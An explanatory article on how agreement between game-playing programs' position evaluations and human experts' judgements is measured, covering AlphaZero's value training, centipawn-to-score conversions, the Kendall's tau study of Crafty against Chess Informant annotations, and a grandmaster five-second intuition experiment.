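# Do game-playing networks and human experts agree on who stands better? How the agreement is measured and what it shows

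## Network evaluations, expert judgements and what comparing them requires

Position evaluation means judging which side stands better at a given point in a board game, and by how much. Strong human players judge from experience and express the result in words, symbols or ratings, or through the moves they choose. Game-playing programs use a value function, which maps a position to an estimate of its expected result. For decades chess programmers wrote this function by hand and built human opinion into it. The programs that became famous from 2017 onwards learn it in a neural network, some without using any human games. Whether their evaluations agree with those of human experts therefore has to be tested, and researchers have studied this in chess, backgammon, Go and several smaller games.

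A network's output and an expert's opinion come in different units. They can also be estimates of different things, even for the same position, and comparing them without accounting for this will produce apparent disagreements that do not exist.

### What self-play trains a value function to predict

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes hand-written evaluation using the 2016 version of Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish scored a position by multiplying each of a long list of features, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, by a weight and adding up the results. Human grandmasters had helped to craft features of this kind, so some agreement with grandmasters was built into the evaluation.

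The same paper introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program with no such list. Its network takes a position s and has two outputs, (p, v) = f(s). The first, p, assigns a probability to each move. The second, v, is the value: a single number between −1 and +1 that approximates the expected outcome z, where a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. At the start of training the network's parameters θ are random. The program plays against itself, every position in a finished game receives the game's result as its label, and an optimiser adjusts θ to reduce the loss

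l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The second term pulls p towards π, the move probabilities that the program's search produced, and the third keeps the parameters small. The first term shapes the value function. Suppose positions of a certain kind end in a win (scored 1) with frequency q and in a loss (scored 0) otherwise. The average squared error is then q(1 − v)² + (1 − q)v², which is smallest at v = q. A contributor to Spight's *On the accuracy of winrates*, a 2018 Go forum discussion, explained that if two thirds of such games end in wins, training pulls the output towards 1 two thirds of the time and towards 0 the rest, so it settles near two thirds. Since the same middlegame position seldom recurs, the network has to generalise from similar ones.

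The value therefore forecasts results in the kind of game the network was trained on. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a rolling queue in which new self-play games replace old ones, so that the network learns from play close to its current strength. Those games are quick and slightly randomised. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues used 800 search simulations per move, added noise to the move probabilities and, for the first 30 half-moves, drew moves at random in proportion to how much the search favoured them. White scored 54.1% in such games at the end of training, but 51.8% when the network had one second per move and 50.8% when it had a minute. A network that fits its training data well should therefore put the starting position at about 54% for White, which is higher than White's score in the slower games.

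The same training procedure can be used for different games, but the function it learns is specific to one game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that AlphaZero's chess network cannot play Go well. Agreement with experts in one game is therefore weak evidence of agreement in another.

### The raw value and the searched value

The raw network value is the number v that the network outputs in one pass, without examining any moves. When AlphaZero plays, its search (Monte Carlo tree search) computes thousands of these values. Each simulation in the search follows a promising line to a new position, evaluates that position with the network and passes the result back up the line. The searched value of the original position is in effect an average of the raw values of later positions.

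A judgement made by looking at the board can differ greatly from one made after calculating moves. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, illustrates this with the "Greek gift", a well-known bishop sacrifice on h7. In his example, material is equal and White has a little more space, so the position looks slightly better for White. Calculating a few moves ahead leads to positions in which White either gives checkmate or wins material. This raises the verdict on the original position to a significant advantage, without changing any general opinion about space or king safety.

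That is why only the raw value counts as the network's own judgement. A searched value also depends on the search algorithm, the hardware and the time allowed, and an expert may agree with it because both found the same tactic. Search can also distort the value. Another post in *On the accuracy of winrates* gives a hypothetical example in which two moves stand at 70% and 65% after a few thousand simulations, and the program then finds a refutation of the first. The correct value of that move is 30%, but the displayed figure falls slowly because the average still includes the earlier, mistaken simulations. AutoGo, a Go-playing website, shows users both the raw and searched values for each top move, so they can see which moves search re-evaluates.

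Experts also search, so an opinion formed at a glance should be compared with a network's raw value, and one formed after half an hour of analysis with a searched value. The most familiar computer evaluation in chess, the score Stockfish shows on screen, comes from a deep search. Stockfish's developers removed its hand-written evaluation in August 2023, according to wiki text quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, so a network now supplies all the evaluations used in that search.

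### Units and conversions

Draws are rare in Go, so the usual output is a win probability. The value output of KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, predicts whether the player will win or lose (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019). Chess evaluations must also account for draws. The formula (v + 1)/2 converts AlphaZero's v to an expected score, with a draw worth half a point. But v = 0 could mean a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing, so some programs give separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

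Most chess players know engine scores in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn. Lichess, a large chess server, publishes the formula with which it turns them into percentages:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

For a lead of one pawn, the exponential is exp(−0.368), or about 0.692, and the formula gives 59.1%. *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022) describes fitting the constant to 75,000 data points from human games played on Lichess in June 2022, in which both players were rated at least 2300 and had at least eight minutes each. "Win%" is a loose name for the result, which makes sense as an expected score. At zero centipawns the formula gives 50%, whereas Stockfish's documentation describes a score of zero, between two copies of the program, as nearly always a draw.

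In *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, a chess blogger refitted the same curve to recent classical games between closely matched players of grandmaster strength. The fitted constant, 0.007545, gives a player who is one pawn ahead an expected score of 68%. The expected score is higher still when Stockfish plays itself, at about 75%. According to a post in *New Stockfish 15,1 evaluations*, the program's own model predicts 49.7% wins, 50.3% draws and no losses at +1.00.

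| Games behind the conversion | Expected score with a one-pawn lead |
|---|---|
| Lichess players rated 2300 or more, eight minutes or longer | 59% |
| Grandmaster-level players, classical time controls | 68% |
| Stockfish against itself, 60 seconds plus 0.6 per move | 75% |

Some of the difference probably comes from the unit rather than from skill, because the centipawn has changed size. In November 2022 Stockfish's developers redefined 100 centipawns as the lead with which the program wins half its games against itself. According to the notes to that change, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), the same lead had registered as 134 centipawns in April 2022 and 167 in July. The Lichess data fall between those dates. If Lichess was running a Stockfish of that period, one pawn on the new scale corresponds to 134 to 167 centipawns on the old, and the Lichess formula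 then gives 62% to 65%. If the grandmaster fit used the new scale, the unit would explain between a third and two thirds of the gap between the first two rows. The developers rescaled the centipawn again on 1 September 2026, without changing how the program plays. A position that showed 78 centipawns the day before now shows about 100, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026).

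Since version 16, Stockfish has displayed a score near 200 pawns when it finds a forced route into an endgame that a tablebase (a database of exact results) lists as won. One such position can dominate a sample's average or linear correlation. *Value and Points Expectation* (2025), a set of University at Buffalo course notes, objects more generally that programmers may transform their engines' scores in any way that preserves the order of moves, and that the slope of the conversion from engine score to expected game result depends on the players' rating. Measures that use only the order of positions, such as the rank correlation Kendall's tau, avoid much of this trouble.

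Go has a second scale, the number of points by which a player is ahead. White receives komi, usually 6.5 or 7.5 points, as compensation for moving second. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained with separate win-rate outputs for 41 values of komi. In one position from the paper, Black's win rate is 68% with a komi of 0.5, 51% with 4.5, 42% with 5.5 and 34% with 7.5. The win rate crosses 50% at a komi of about five, so Black is about five points ahead on the board but more likely than not to lose with the usual 7.5. An expert who counts only the points on the board and a network that outputs 34% could therefore seem to disagree about this position even though their judgements are consistent.

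### The forms an expert's judgement takes

Chess annotators use seven assessment symbols, which run from a decisive advantage for Black through equality to a decisive advantage for White. The symbols are ordered but not evenly spaced by definition, so the step from "equal" to "slightly better" may differ in size from the next one up. Experimenters can instead ask for a numerical rating, which is finer, but two experts with the same opinion may give different numbers. They can also ask which of two positions an expert would rather play, which requires no scale but only ranks the positions.

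Verbal comments are richer but harder to score. Tomašev and colleagues had no human games to compare with AlphaZero's play under altered rules of chess, so they asked the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik for a qualitative assessment to accompany their statistics. But experts often cannot put their reasons into words. Klein retells a story from Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, author of the chess program Shredder, who wanted to correct a fault in the program's positional play. When he asked a strong player what was wrong with one of its moves, the player could say only that one doesn't play like that.

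The moves that experts have played are by far the most plentiful record of their opinions, but they are at best indirect evidence of how experts evaluate positions. A move shows which of the positions within reach a player prefers, not whether those positions are good, since someone with a lost game still looks for the best move. Two players can therefore choose the same move while one believes he is winning and the other believes he is worse. Calculation, habit, the clock and the opponent's known weaknesses also affect the choice. Klein suspects that people skip between lines, forget candidate moves and finally decide by instinct, as he says he does himself. Programs don't always play the move they value most highly either. AlphaZero plays the move that its search visited most often, which is usually but not necessarily the one with the highest value.

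### Better against whom?

"White is better" can be a claim about perfect play, a forecast of the result between strong programs, or a forecast of the result between humans. Every game of perfect information has an optimal value function, which *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) defines as the outcome from each position when all players play perfectly. In chess this function takes only the values win, draw and loss, so there are no slight advantages. Chess Programming Wiki's *Evaluation* notes that a program that could see to the end of every line would need to look only one move ahead. Backgammon differs because the dice leave the result uncertain even between perfect players. Through self-play, a network learns to forecast results between strong programs. Wu and colleagues describe AlphaGo's value network as an estimate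 of results under the program's own play, used in place of the unknown optimal value. An experienced player has mostly had the chance to observe results between humans.

White's expected score from the starting position of chess depends on who is assumed to be playing. Most authorities believe that the game is a draw with perfect play, which gives White 50%. When AlphaZero played itself, White scored between 50.8% and 54.1%, depending on the conditions. In human games that open with White's king's pawn moving two squares, White won 33%, drew 42% and lost 25%, for a score of 54%, according to results posted in the Lichess forum thread *engine 03 for white*.

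In quiet positions, the result with perfect play, the expected score between programs and the expected score between people tend to agree. They differ when one side's task is much harder than the other's. Suppose White has sacrificed a piece for an attack, and the position is a draw with perfect play, but only if Black finds five precise moves in a row. A strong program finds them nearly every time, so self-play pushes the network's value towards 50%. If a human defender finds each move with a probability of 0.9 and loses if he misses one, he survives all five with a probability of 0.9⁵, about 0.59. White's expected score is then 0.41 + 0.59/2, or roughly 70%. The 0.9 is invented, but similar values would also give White a clear advantage. A grandmaster who calls the position clearly better for White and a network that outputs 50% can therefore both be right, because the grandmaster is judging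 games between people and the network's value reflects games between programs.

Who is playing can matter more than even a very large material advantage. Leela Chess Zero's *leela odds challenges on lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026) offered $300 to the first player to reach an overall plus score, with at least ten wins, in three-minute games in which the program gives up its queen for a knight. The challenge was open mainly to titled and other highly rated players. Between equal opponents, the side without the queen would have a hopeless position, so the prize makes sense only because strong humans lose many of these games.

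### The arbiter

When a human and a network disagree, comparing their judgements cannot show which is right. Settling that takes a solved game or tablebase, a much deeper search, or a large number of games played out from the position. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tests KataGo against an exact solver on Go endgame puzzles, using a strong and a weak network and various amounts of search, including none. Adding human answers to the same puzzles would allow both human and network judgements to be checked against the solver.

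The standard used to judge a disagreement also determines which meaning of "better" is being tested. A tablebase gives the result under perfect play but doesn't measure how hard the position is for people. A deep search by a strong engine approximates the result between programs. If the expert's claim was about human games, only human results can test it, and an engine evaluation that contradicts it proves little. For the besieged Black king above, a tablebase would support the network's evaluation, while a database of human games would support the grandmaster's.

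An arbiter must also be independent of the parties, and a deeper search that uses the network under test is not fully independent. Spight looked at one Go game that the program Leela Elf had analysed at two depths, and used the difference between the two win rates at each move to estimate the shallower search's error. If the errors were random from move to move, the sign of the difference should have flipped about 68 times, but it flipped only 50 times. One game is thin evidence, but the result fits the expectation that a feature that misleads the evaluation will stay on the board for many moves and mislead it each time. Doubling the search exposes some of these errors, but not those that both depths share. The result also suggests that twenty positions from one game provide far less evidence than twenty positions from twenty games, a caution that the Buffalo notes raise about their own data.

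Given a reliable independent standard for who stands better, the positions that both the human and the network misjudge become as informative as those on which they disagree. Two good judges will often agree simply because both are often right. If they also make the same mistakes more often than their separate accuracies predict, which researchers call error consistency, their similarity goes beyond competence. That similarity could still have different causes in the player and the program. To find out whether a network represents a concept such as king safety, researchers have to examine its internal activations, using simple models called probes that they train to detect the concept.

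## Chess annotators' symbols compared with an engine's scores

The *Chess Informant* volumes collect important games with notes by qualified players, who mark many positions with the seven assessment symbols. Gomboc, Buro and Marsland, in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance*, took 649,698 of these positions, from games played between January 1966 and September 2002, and compared the symbols with the scores of the chess engine Crafty. They wanted to tell whether a change to an engine's evaluation was an improvement without playing hundreds of games, by checking whether it brought the engine's ordering of positions closer to the annotators'.

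Crafty had no neural network. Its author, Robert Hyatt, wrote its evaluation function by hand, with adjustable weights on features such as blocked pawns and king safety. The study's results therefore do not show how closely a learned value function agrees with experts. The same method works for a network, however, because it only requires a way to rank positions, and a network's value output can rank them just as a centipawn score does.

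### Order without distances

The seven symbols form an ordinal scale, meaning that they have an order but no defined spacing. Numbering them from 1 to 7 and using ordinary arithmetic would place a decisive advantage exactly three times as far from equality as a slight one, and nothing in how annotators use the symbols supports that. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who introduced this classification of scales, argued that researchers should not draw conclusions from such arithmetic, because a different and equally legitimate numbering could change those conclusions. His position is controversial, and many social scientists average ordinal data anyway. Gomboc and colleagues avoid the dispute by choosing a measure that uses only order.

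The paper treats engine scores as ordinal too, since equal steps in score are not equal steps in winning chances. With the Lichess conversion formula, for example, the first pawn of advantage adds about 9 percentage points to the expected score and the ninth adds about 1.5. The paper considers the steps nearly even between −200 and +200 centipawns, the range that contains most of the scores that matter to the result. An engine's search also relies mainly on order, because at each step it basically checks whether one position is better than another. The size of the difference matters only for some time-saving shortcuts.

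The comparison excludes two other common symbols, "unclear" and "with compensation for the material", because annotators use them inconsistently. That was reasonable, but it probably removed some of the most interesting cases. An engine that relies heavily on counting material is especially likely to disagree with a grandmaster when a player has given up material for an attack or better-placed pieces.

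### Kendall's tau

Take any two positions. If the annotator and the engine both prefer the same one from White's point of view, the pair is concordant. If they prefer different ones, it is discordant. If either of them rates the two positions equal, it is neither. Kendall's tau, the measure the authors chose, is

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

and m positions give m(m − 1)/2 pairs. With no ties, tau runs from −1, for completely opposite orders, to +1, for identical ones. A judge whose scores have nothing to do with the annotator's gets a tau of about zero.

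The article works through an invented example of 14 positions, two for each symbol.

| Annotator's verdict | Engine's scores, in pawns |
|---|---|
| Black has a decisive advantage | −1.2 and 0.6 |
| Black has the upper hand | −0.1 and 0.0 |
| Black stands slightly better | −0.4 and −0.1 |
| Even | 0.0 and 0.0 |
| White stands slightly better | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| White has the upper hand | −0.4 and 2.4 |
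| White has a decisive advantage | −0.1 and 0.9 |

Fourteen positions make 91 pairs. The position with a score of −1.2 is at the bottom of both orders, so it forms concordant pairs with all 12 positions that have a different symbol. The other position with a decisive advantage for Black has a score of +0.6 and is in 8 discordant pairs. In total, 51 pairs are concordant and 25 are discordant. In 7 of the remaining 15 pairs, the annotator gives both positions the same symbol, and in the other 8, only the engine's scores are equal. Tau is therefore (51 − 25)/91, or 0.2857. The annotator's symbols and the engine's scores give the same order for 67% of the 76 pairs in which neither has a tie.

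The better-known alternative to tau is Spearman's correlation, which replaces each judge's scores with ranks and then applies the usual formula for linear correlation. The paper uses tau mainly because it directly counts what an engine needs to get right, which of two positions is better. Spearman's correlation depends on squared differences in rank, so a few badly misplaced positions can change it a lot, and it can rise even if the engine orders no more pairs correctly. The paper argues that tau can rise only if the engine orders more pairs correctly. That is slightly too strong, because tau also rises when the engine rates two positions equal after previously ordering them the opposite way from the annotator.

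Speed was also a reason for using tau. An earlier conference paper, *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation* (Gomboc, Marsland and Buro, 2004), reported that tau was significantly quicker to compute on large data sets. The journal article claims only that it is no slower. Comparing every pair of positions directly would be very slow, so the method counts positions in a grid, with a row for each symbol and a column for each distinct engine score. Every position below and to the right of a given cell is concordant with the positions in that cell, and running totals give the number in any such block immediately. For a sample of 32,768 positions, this replaces about 537 million comparisons with a grid of roughly 92,000 cells.

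### Agreement at ten search depths

Tau was computed for Crafty's scores at search depths from one to ten, where depth is the number of half-moves the engine looks ahead. The 649,698 positions form 211 billion pairs.

| Search depth | Concordant pairs (billions) | Discordant pairs (billions) | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110.4 | 65.3 | 0.2136 |
| 2 | 127.1 | 48.9 | 0.3705 |
| 4 | 141.5 | 36.5 | 0.4975 |
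| 7 | 151.0 | 29.6 | 0.5753 |
| 8 | 152.8 | 22.9 | 0.6153 |
| 10 | 155.3 | 20.4 | 0.6388 |

A tau of 0.64 reflects stronger agreement than it may suggest, because ties keep tau from reaching 1 with these data. Two positions with the same symbol cannot form a concordant pair, but they still count in the total number of pairs. The number of positions with each symbol determines how much this lowers the maximum tau.

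| Annotator's verdict | Black to move | White to move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White has a decisive advantage | 153,182 | 1,720 | 154,902 |
| White has the upper hand | 123,261 | 6,513 | 129,774 |
| White stands slightly better | 65,965 | 15,543 | 81,508 |
| Even | 35,341 | 72,737 | 108,078 |
| Black stands slightly better | 5,205 | 32,775 | 37,980 |
| Black has the upper hand | 2,522 | 55,742 | 58,264 |
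| Black has a decisive advantage | 889 | 78,303 | 79,192 |

The article and the master's thesis behind it, *Tuning Evaluation Functions by Maximizing Concordance* (Gomboc, 2004), both list a total of 130,134 for "White has the upper hand". This is almost certainly an error, because the two entries in that row add up to 129,774, and only that figure brings the seven categories to 649,698.

In about 35.1 billion of the 211.1 billion pairs, both positions have the same symbol, so an engine that never contradicted the annotators would still reach a tau of only 175.9/211.1, or 0.83. Among pairs in which Crafty and the annotators each rate one position above the other, they agree on the order in 88% at depth 10 and 63% at depth 1, whereas guessing would give 50%. These percentages are easier to interpret than tau, and they allow comparisons between samples with different numbers of ties.

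The published pair counts contain an error. Concordant and discordant pairs together cannot exceed 175.9 billion, but their published total does at every depth from 2 to 7, by as much as 4.6 billion at depth 7. The conference paper covered depths 1 to 7, and the last three depths were added later, perhaps after a correction to the counting that wasn't applied to the older rows. The excess could change tau by about 0.02 at most, which is too small to explain the overall rise from 0.21 to 0.64 but may account for part of the jump between depths 7 and 8.

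The authors take the steady rise as evidence that tau measures the quality of an engine's decisions, because engines are known to play better when they search more deeply. The rise also suggests that the annotators were often right. If their symbols had been little more than first impressions, better engine scores would not have kept moving towards them. The authors expected the rise to level off eventually, partly because deeper search brings diminishing returns and partly because the engine would at some point become more accurate than the annotators.

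An engine can agree with the annotators on 88% of pairs overall and still disagree often on close calls. In more than a third of the pairs with different symbols, one position favours White and the other favours Black, and a competent engine should get most of those right. Only 29% of the pairs involve neighbouring symbols, such as "even" and "slightly better". If all of Crafty's contradictions at depth 10 fell on those pairs, it would order 59% of them as the annotators did. The true figure is probably higher, since an engine also makes some large errors, but it cannot be calculated from the published totals, which combine all pairs.

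### What annotators mark, and when

When annotators judge that one player stands better, that player has just moved in 94% of the unequal verdicts and 99% of the decisive ones. Presumably annotators tend to end a line of analysis with the move that establishes the advantage and put the symbol there. Gomboc and colleagues saw that a learning program could wrongly learn from this habit that having the move is a disadvantage.

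The effect of this habit can be calculated from the same counts. A judge who knew only whose turn it was could rate every position with Black to move as better for White than every position with White to move. This judge would agree with the annotators on 94.1 billion pairs, contradict them on 2.6 billion and rate the two positions equal in the rest. The resulting tau would be 0.43, higher than Crafty's 0.41 at depth 3.

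Hyatt did not fit Crafty's standard weights to these symbols, so Crafty's agreement with the annotators is unlikely to come from this shortcut. But anyone who trains a network on annotators' symbols and then reports high agreement with annotators needs to rule the shortcut out, most simply by comparing only positions with the same side to move.

The habit may have lowered some of Crafty's results. Tau rises sharply at each even search depth and only slightly at the odd depths that follow. The paper links this to the extra work that an even depth requires. Another possible cause is that an odd-depth search gives the side to move one more move than its opponent, which tends to inflate that side's score. In this sample, the side to move is usually the one the annotators consider worse.

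The sample is also uneven. Positions that favour White make up 56% of it and positions that favour Black 27%. Decisive advantages account for 36%, although they are of little use for studying fine judgement. Annotators also choose which positions to mark. In *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases*, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2014) suspect that they concentrate on "interesting" positions, whose evaluation is not entirely clear, and rarely bother to mark one in which a player is a queen down.

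Comparing positions across the whole collection also introduces differences between annotators. Wirth and Fürnkranz point out that one annotator may call an advantage decisive where another would call it moderate, so they compare only positions from the same game. Gomboc and colleagues compared every position with every other, and some of the discordant pairs must come from annotators applying different standards. The data cannot be used to estimate how reliable any one expert is, or what tau two good annotators would reach with each other, because they contain no set of positions that several experts judged independently.

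Computers may have influenced the annotators' assessments too. Wirth and Fürnkranz note in *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations* that an annotator works without time limits and can consult colleagues, books or computers. The *Chess Informant* sample runs to 2002, by which time grandmasters had strong engines at home. Some of the agreement in the later volumes may therefore be between Crafty and another program whose assessment the annotator had accepted. Splitting the results by decade would help to show whether this happened, but the article reports only the combined figures.

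### Tuning an engine to agree with annotators

After measuring agreement, Gomboc and colleagues tried to increase it by adjusting eleven of Crafty's weights. These were the values of the bishop and knight, three bonuses for well-placed rooks, and six factors that scaled whole groups of terms, such as those for pawn structure and king safety. The values of the pawn, rook and queen stayed fixed. In each round, a program tried each weight slightly higher and slightly lower, computed tau for these 22 settings and the current one, and moved the weights in the directions that raised tau. The training data were 32,768 positions drawn at random from the full set, and Crafty searched up to 16,384 positions to score each one.

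The first experiment began with a deliberately spoiled evaluation, in which all eleven weights were set to 50, making a bishop or a knight worth half a pawn. As the rounds of tuning went on, the retuned program played against standard Crafty. The games started from 30 opening positions that the grandmaster John Nunn chose for variety and complexity, and 200 common ones that the programmer Don Dailey assembled.

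| Rounds of tuning | Score from Nunn's positions (60 games) | Score from Dailey's positions (400 games) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.83% | 2.38% |
| 100 | 12.50% | 6.88% |
| 200 | 40.83% | 35.00% |
| 300 | 56.67% | 51.00% |
| 400 | 55.00% | 50.13% |
| 500 | 51.67% | 44.63% |
| 600 | 49.17% | 49.50% |

Tuning with annotators' symbols alone was enough to repair a ruined evaluation. The values of the bishop and the knight rose to nearly three pawns, and after 300 rounds the program played as well as the version that Hyatt had tuned by hand over years. The next 300 rounds brought no further gain. The paper reports a small decline after round 400, but the evidence for it is weak. A score from 60 games has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the fall from 56.67% to 49.17% could easily be chance. In the longer matches, the score dropped to 44.63% and then recovered.

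The second experiment gives clearer evidence that a program can agree more with annotators and yet play worse. The tuning program started from Crafty's standard weights, and over 150 rounds tau rose from 0.4186 to 0.5130, according to the conference paper by Gomboc and colleagues. The tuned program scored 52.50% against standard Crafty after 50 rounds, 34.17% after 125 and 42.50% after 150. The score of 34.17% is more than three standard errors below an even result. The first experiment had ended with a tau of only 0.3909 and a program about as strong as the standard one. Of the standard weights and the final weights from each experiment, those from the second experiment thus agreed best with the annotators but played worst.

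Two of the weights caused the problem. The factor for king safety rose from 100 to 362, and the factor for treating the engine's own king differently from its opponent's fell from −40 to −132. As a result, Crafty gave extreme weight to the safety of its own king and almost none to the safety of the other. Tuning only the other nine weights, with these two held constant, produced no significant difference in strength from standard Crafty.

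They attributed the result to the sample. Tau counts every pair equally, so a tuning program can raise it by getting the common symbols right at the expense of the rare ones. To test this, they built a stratified sample with 2,341 positions for every combination of symbol and side to move. Two combinations had too few positions. For instance, only 889 had a decisive advantage for Black with Black to move. They filled the gaps by taking positions with the right symbol but the wrong side to move, letting Crafty play its best move and keeping the symbol. These positions make up about 6% of the sample, and in some of them the symbol may be wrong because Crafty's move was a mistake.

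Tuning on the stratified sample no longer produced runaway king-safety weights, and the retuned program stayed close to standard strength for 3,200 rounds. It averaged 47.7% in the 16 matches after tuning began, slightly below an even result. These figures are noisy, since the program scored 53.33% in the match at round zero, when its weights were still the standard ones.

The stratified sample clearly helped, but the paper's explanation may be incomplete. The sample balanced the side to move as well as the symbols, and the search was also cut to 1,024 positions per assessment to save time. The annotators' habit of favouring whoever has just moved could have produced the strange weights by itself. When Crafty analyses a single position, its own side is presumably the side to move, so a heavy penalty for danger to its own king lowers that side's score. In the random sample, this would have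 raised agreement with the annotators however safe the kings were. Balancing only the symbols, and then only the side to move, would separate the two explanations.

Standard Crafty penalizes blocked pawns, but the factor controlling this penalty began to fall steadily late in the stratified run. Hyatt had included the penalty because his program played mostly against people on internet servers, and people handle blocked positions better than it did. The annotators had no reason to mark a position down just because its pawns were blocked. Hyatt's weight therefore defined "better" by Crafty's prospects against human opponents, while the annotators judged the position without regard to who was playing.

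As early as 1987, the team behind Deep Thought, the chess computer that later became Deep Blue, fitted its evaluation to the winners' moves in 868 grandmaster games. According to Gomboc and colleagues, the team concluded that choosing the grandmaster's move more often was "not really the same thing" as playing better, and found its best settings before agreement reached its maximum. Moves are less direct evidence than symbols of how a player evaluates a position, but both kinds of data led to the same result.

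Using expert data to find a specific fault has worked better. Gerald Tesauro compared Deep Blue's evaluation with a database of expert positions and showed that the 1996 version gave king safety too little weight. The team raised the weights for the 1997 rematch with Garry Kasparov, and later analysis showed that the change was important. The approach goes back at least to 1967, when Arthur Samuel tuned the evaluation of his second checkers program towards experts' moves, as Chess Programming Wiki's *Automated Tuning* describes.

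### Later work with annotation symbols

Wirth and Fürnkranz used a much larger collection, a commercial database with 86,767 annotated games. They compared only positions from the same game and extracted 5.05 million statements that one position was better than another. They then fitted the 16 weights of a different hand-written engine, Cuckoo, to these statements. The resulting program was weaker than the original, and using all the games instead of a tenth of them made almost no difference to its strength.

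The fitted evaluation undervalued the pieces, as would be expected if annotators seldom mark positions with a huge difference in material. To test this, Wirth and Fürnkranz took positions marked as decisive and removed another random piece from the losing side. They added the resulting positions to the training data as even worse for that side. The program improved but remained weaker than the original Cuckoo. Gomboc and colleagues may have done better partly because they left the values of the pawn, rook and queen at Hyatt's settings, so their program did not have to learn them from the symbols.

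Wirth and Fürnkranz's earlier study comes closest to testing a neural network. They used the symbols that annotators attach to moves, from "very poor" to "very good", and took pairs of moves from the same position with different symbols. They followed each move with a short search to reach a quiet position, then trained several kinds of learning program to predict which move had the better symbol. A small neural network did best, correctly predicting 68.7% of pairs that it had not seen in training. Cuckoo's own evaluation, which was not fitted to the annotators' symbols, was right on 66.2%, and the fitted linear evaluation used in the playing program was right on 65.1%.

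These percentages are lower than Crafty's 88% largely because the task is harder. Two moves from one position often lead to positions of similar value, whereas the *Chess Informant* comparison includes many pairs in which White is winning in one position and losing in the other. Move symbols also reflect more than the value of the resulting position. For example, the only move that saves a bad game may earn "very good" even though the player still stands worse. The gap between 66% and 88% therefore mainly shows how strongly the choice of pairs affects measured agreement.

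The network in that study took Cuckoo's 16 hand-written features as input, not the pieces on the board, and learned directly from the annotators' judgements. Its result shows that combining familiar features more flexibly fits experts' judgements slightly better, but it doesn't show whether a network that learned from its own games would judge positions similarly.

Later neural-network projects have often used engine scores instead of annotators' judgments. *Dataset related experimental investigation of chess position evaluation* describes a project that used Stockfish to score about three million positions and built several datasets from the scores, the first with 3 classes and the second with 15. The classes resemble annotators' assessment symbols, but predicting them well shows only that a network agrees with Stockfish. How far it agrees with grandmasters remains unknown.

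Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the *Chess Informant* comparison with a modern network, although the method would need little change. A convenient choice would be a version of Stockfish from between August 2020, when its developers introduced a neural network, and August 2023, when they removed the hand-written evaluation. Either evaluation could supply the values for the same kind of search, so any difference in tau would come from the evaluation. But the network's scores would not be fully independent, because the developers trained it on engine evaluations of millions of positions, made with a moderately deep search, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. If the hand-written function produced those evaluations, part of the network's agreement with grandmasters could come from the people who wrote that function. A network trained only on the results of its own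 games, as AlphaZero's was, would avoid this problem.

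## Grandmasters judging positions in five seconds

The *Chess Informant* annotators had as much time as they liked, and the collection records only one verdict per position. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, avoided both problems by showing the same 56 positions to 63 tournament players for five seconds each and asking them to choose one of the seven assessment symbols for each position. The chess engine Fritz 12 supplied the reference verdicts. The experiment tested theories about expert intuition and involved no neural network, but it measures what very strong players can tell about a position almost at once.

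All the players had an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) of at least 2000, and 17 were rated above 2599. Eight of these were above 2700, a level that only 39 players in the world had reached at the time, and one was above 2800.

The researchers drew the positions at random from recent games between professionals rated around 2600. They avoided games by the very best players, because annotators publish analysis of those immediately and a participant might remember the verdict. For each of the seven symbols they chose four simple positions, averaging 16 pieces, and four complex ones, averaging 25. No king was in check or about to be checkmated. After five seconds the board disappeared and the player picked a symbol, usually within another 2.5 seconds. The error is the number of steps between the player's symbol and Fritz's, so calling an equal position slightly better for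 White is an error of one. This treats all steps as equal in size, which Gomboc and colleagues had been careful not to do.

### The size of the errors

For comparison, someone who answers "equal" every time is wrong by 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps at the seven levels, an average of 12/7, or about 1.71 steps. Someone who picks a symbol at random is wrong by 16/7, or about 2.29 steps, on average.

| Group | Players | Average rating | Mean error in steps | Improvement on always answering "equal" |
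|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate masters | 14 | 2106 | 1.58 | 8% |
| Masters | 15 | 2314 | 1.52 | 11% |
| International players | 17 | 2486 | 1.39 | 19% |
| World-class players | 17 | 2691 | 1.17 | 32% |

The candidate masters barely beat a rule that requires no knowledge of chess. They could still have seen something in the positions, because mean error favors cautious answers over committed ones. Suppose a player calls every position a clear advantage for one side or the other and, when one side is better, picks it 70% of the time. His mean error is exactly 12/7, the same as the rule's, although he plainly knows something. To match the candidate masters by answering this way, he would have to pick the right side 75% of the time, and to match the world-class group, 89%. Real players don't answer like this, so the percentages are only a rough translation, but they suggest that mean error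 makes the players look worse than they were.

Rating explained 44% of the variance in error. The fitted line is

error = 3.148 − 0.000721 × Elo

so 100 rating points are worth about 0.07 of a step. The 44% refers to differences between players' average errors, not to individual answers, which are much harder to predict. Chassy and colleagues also split the answers by response time. Rating then explained between 15% and 19% of the variance for answers given within each of the first four seconds, and almost none for those that took between four and five. The shares are probably lower because each player gave only some of the 56 answers in any one of these intervals, which makes the averages noisier.

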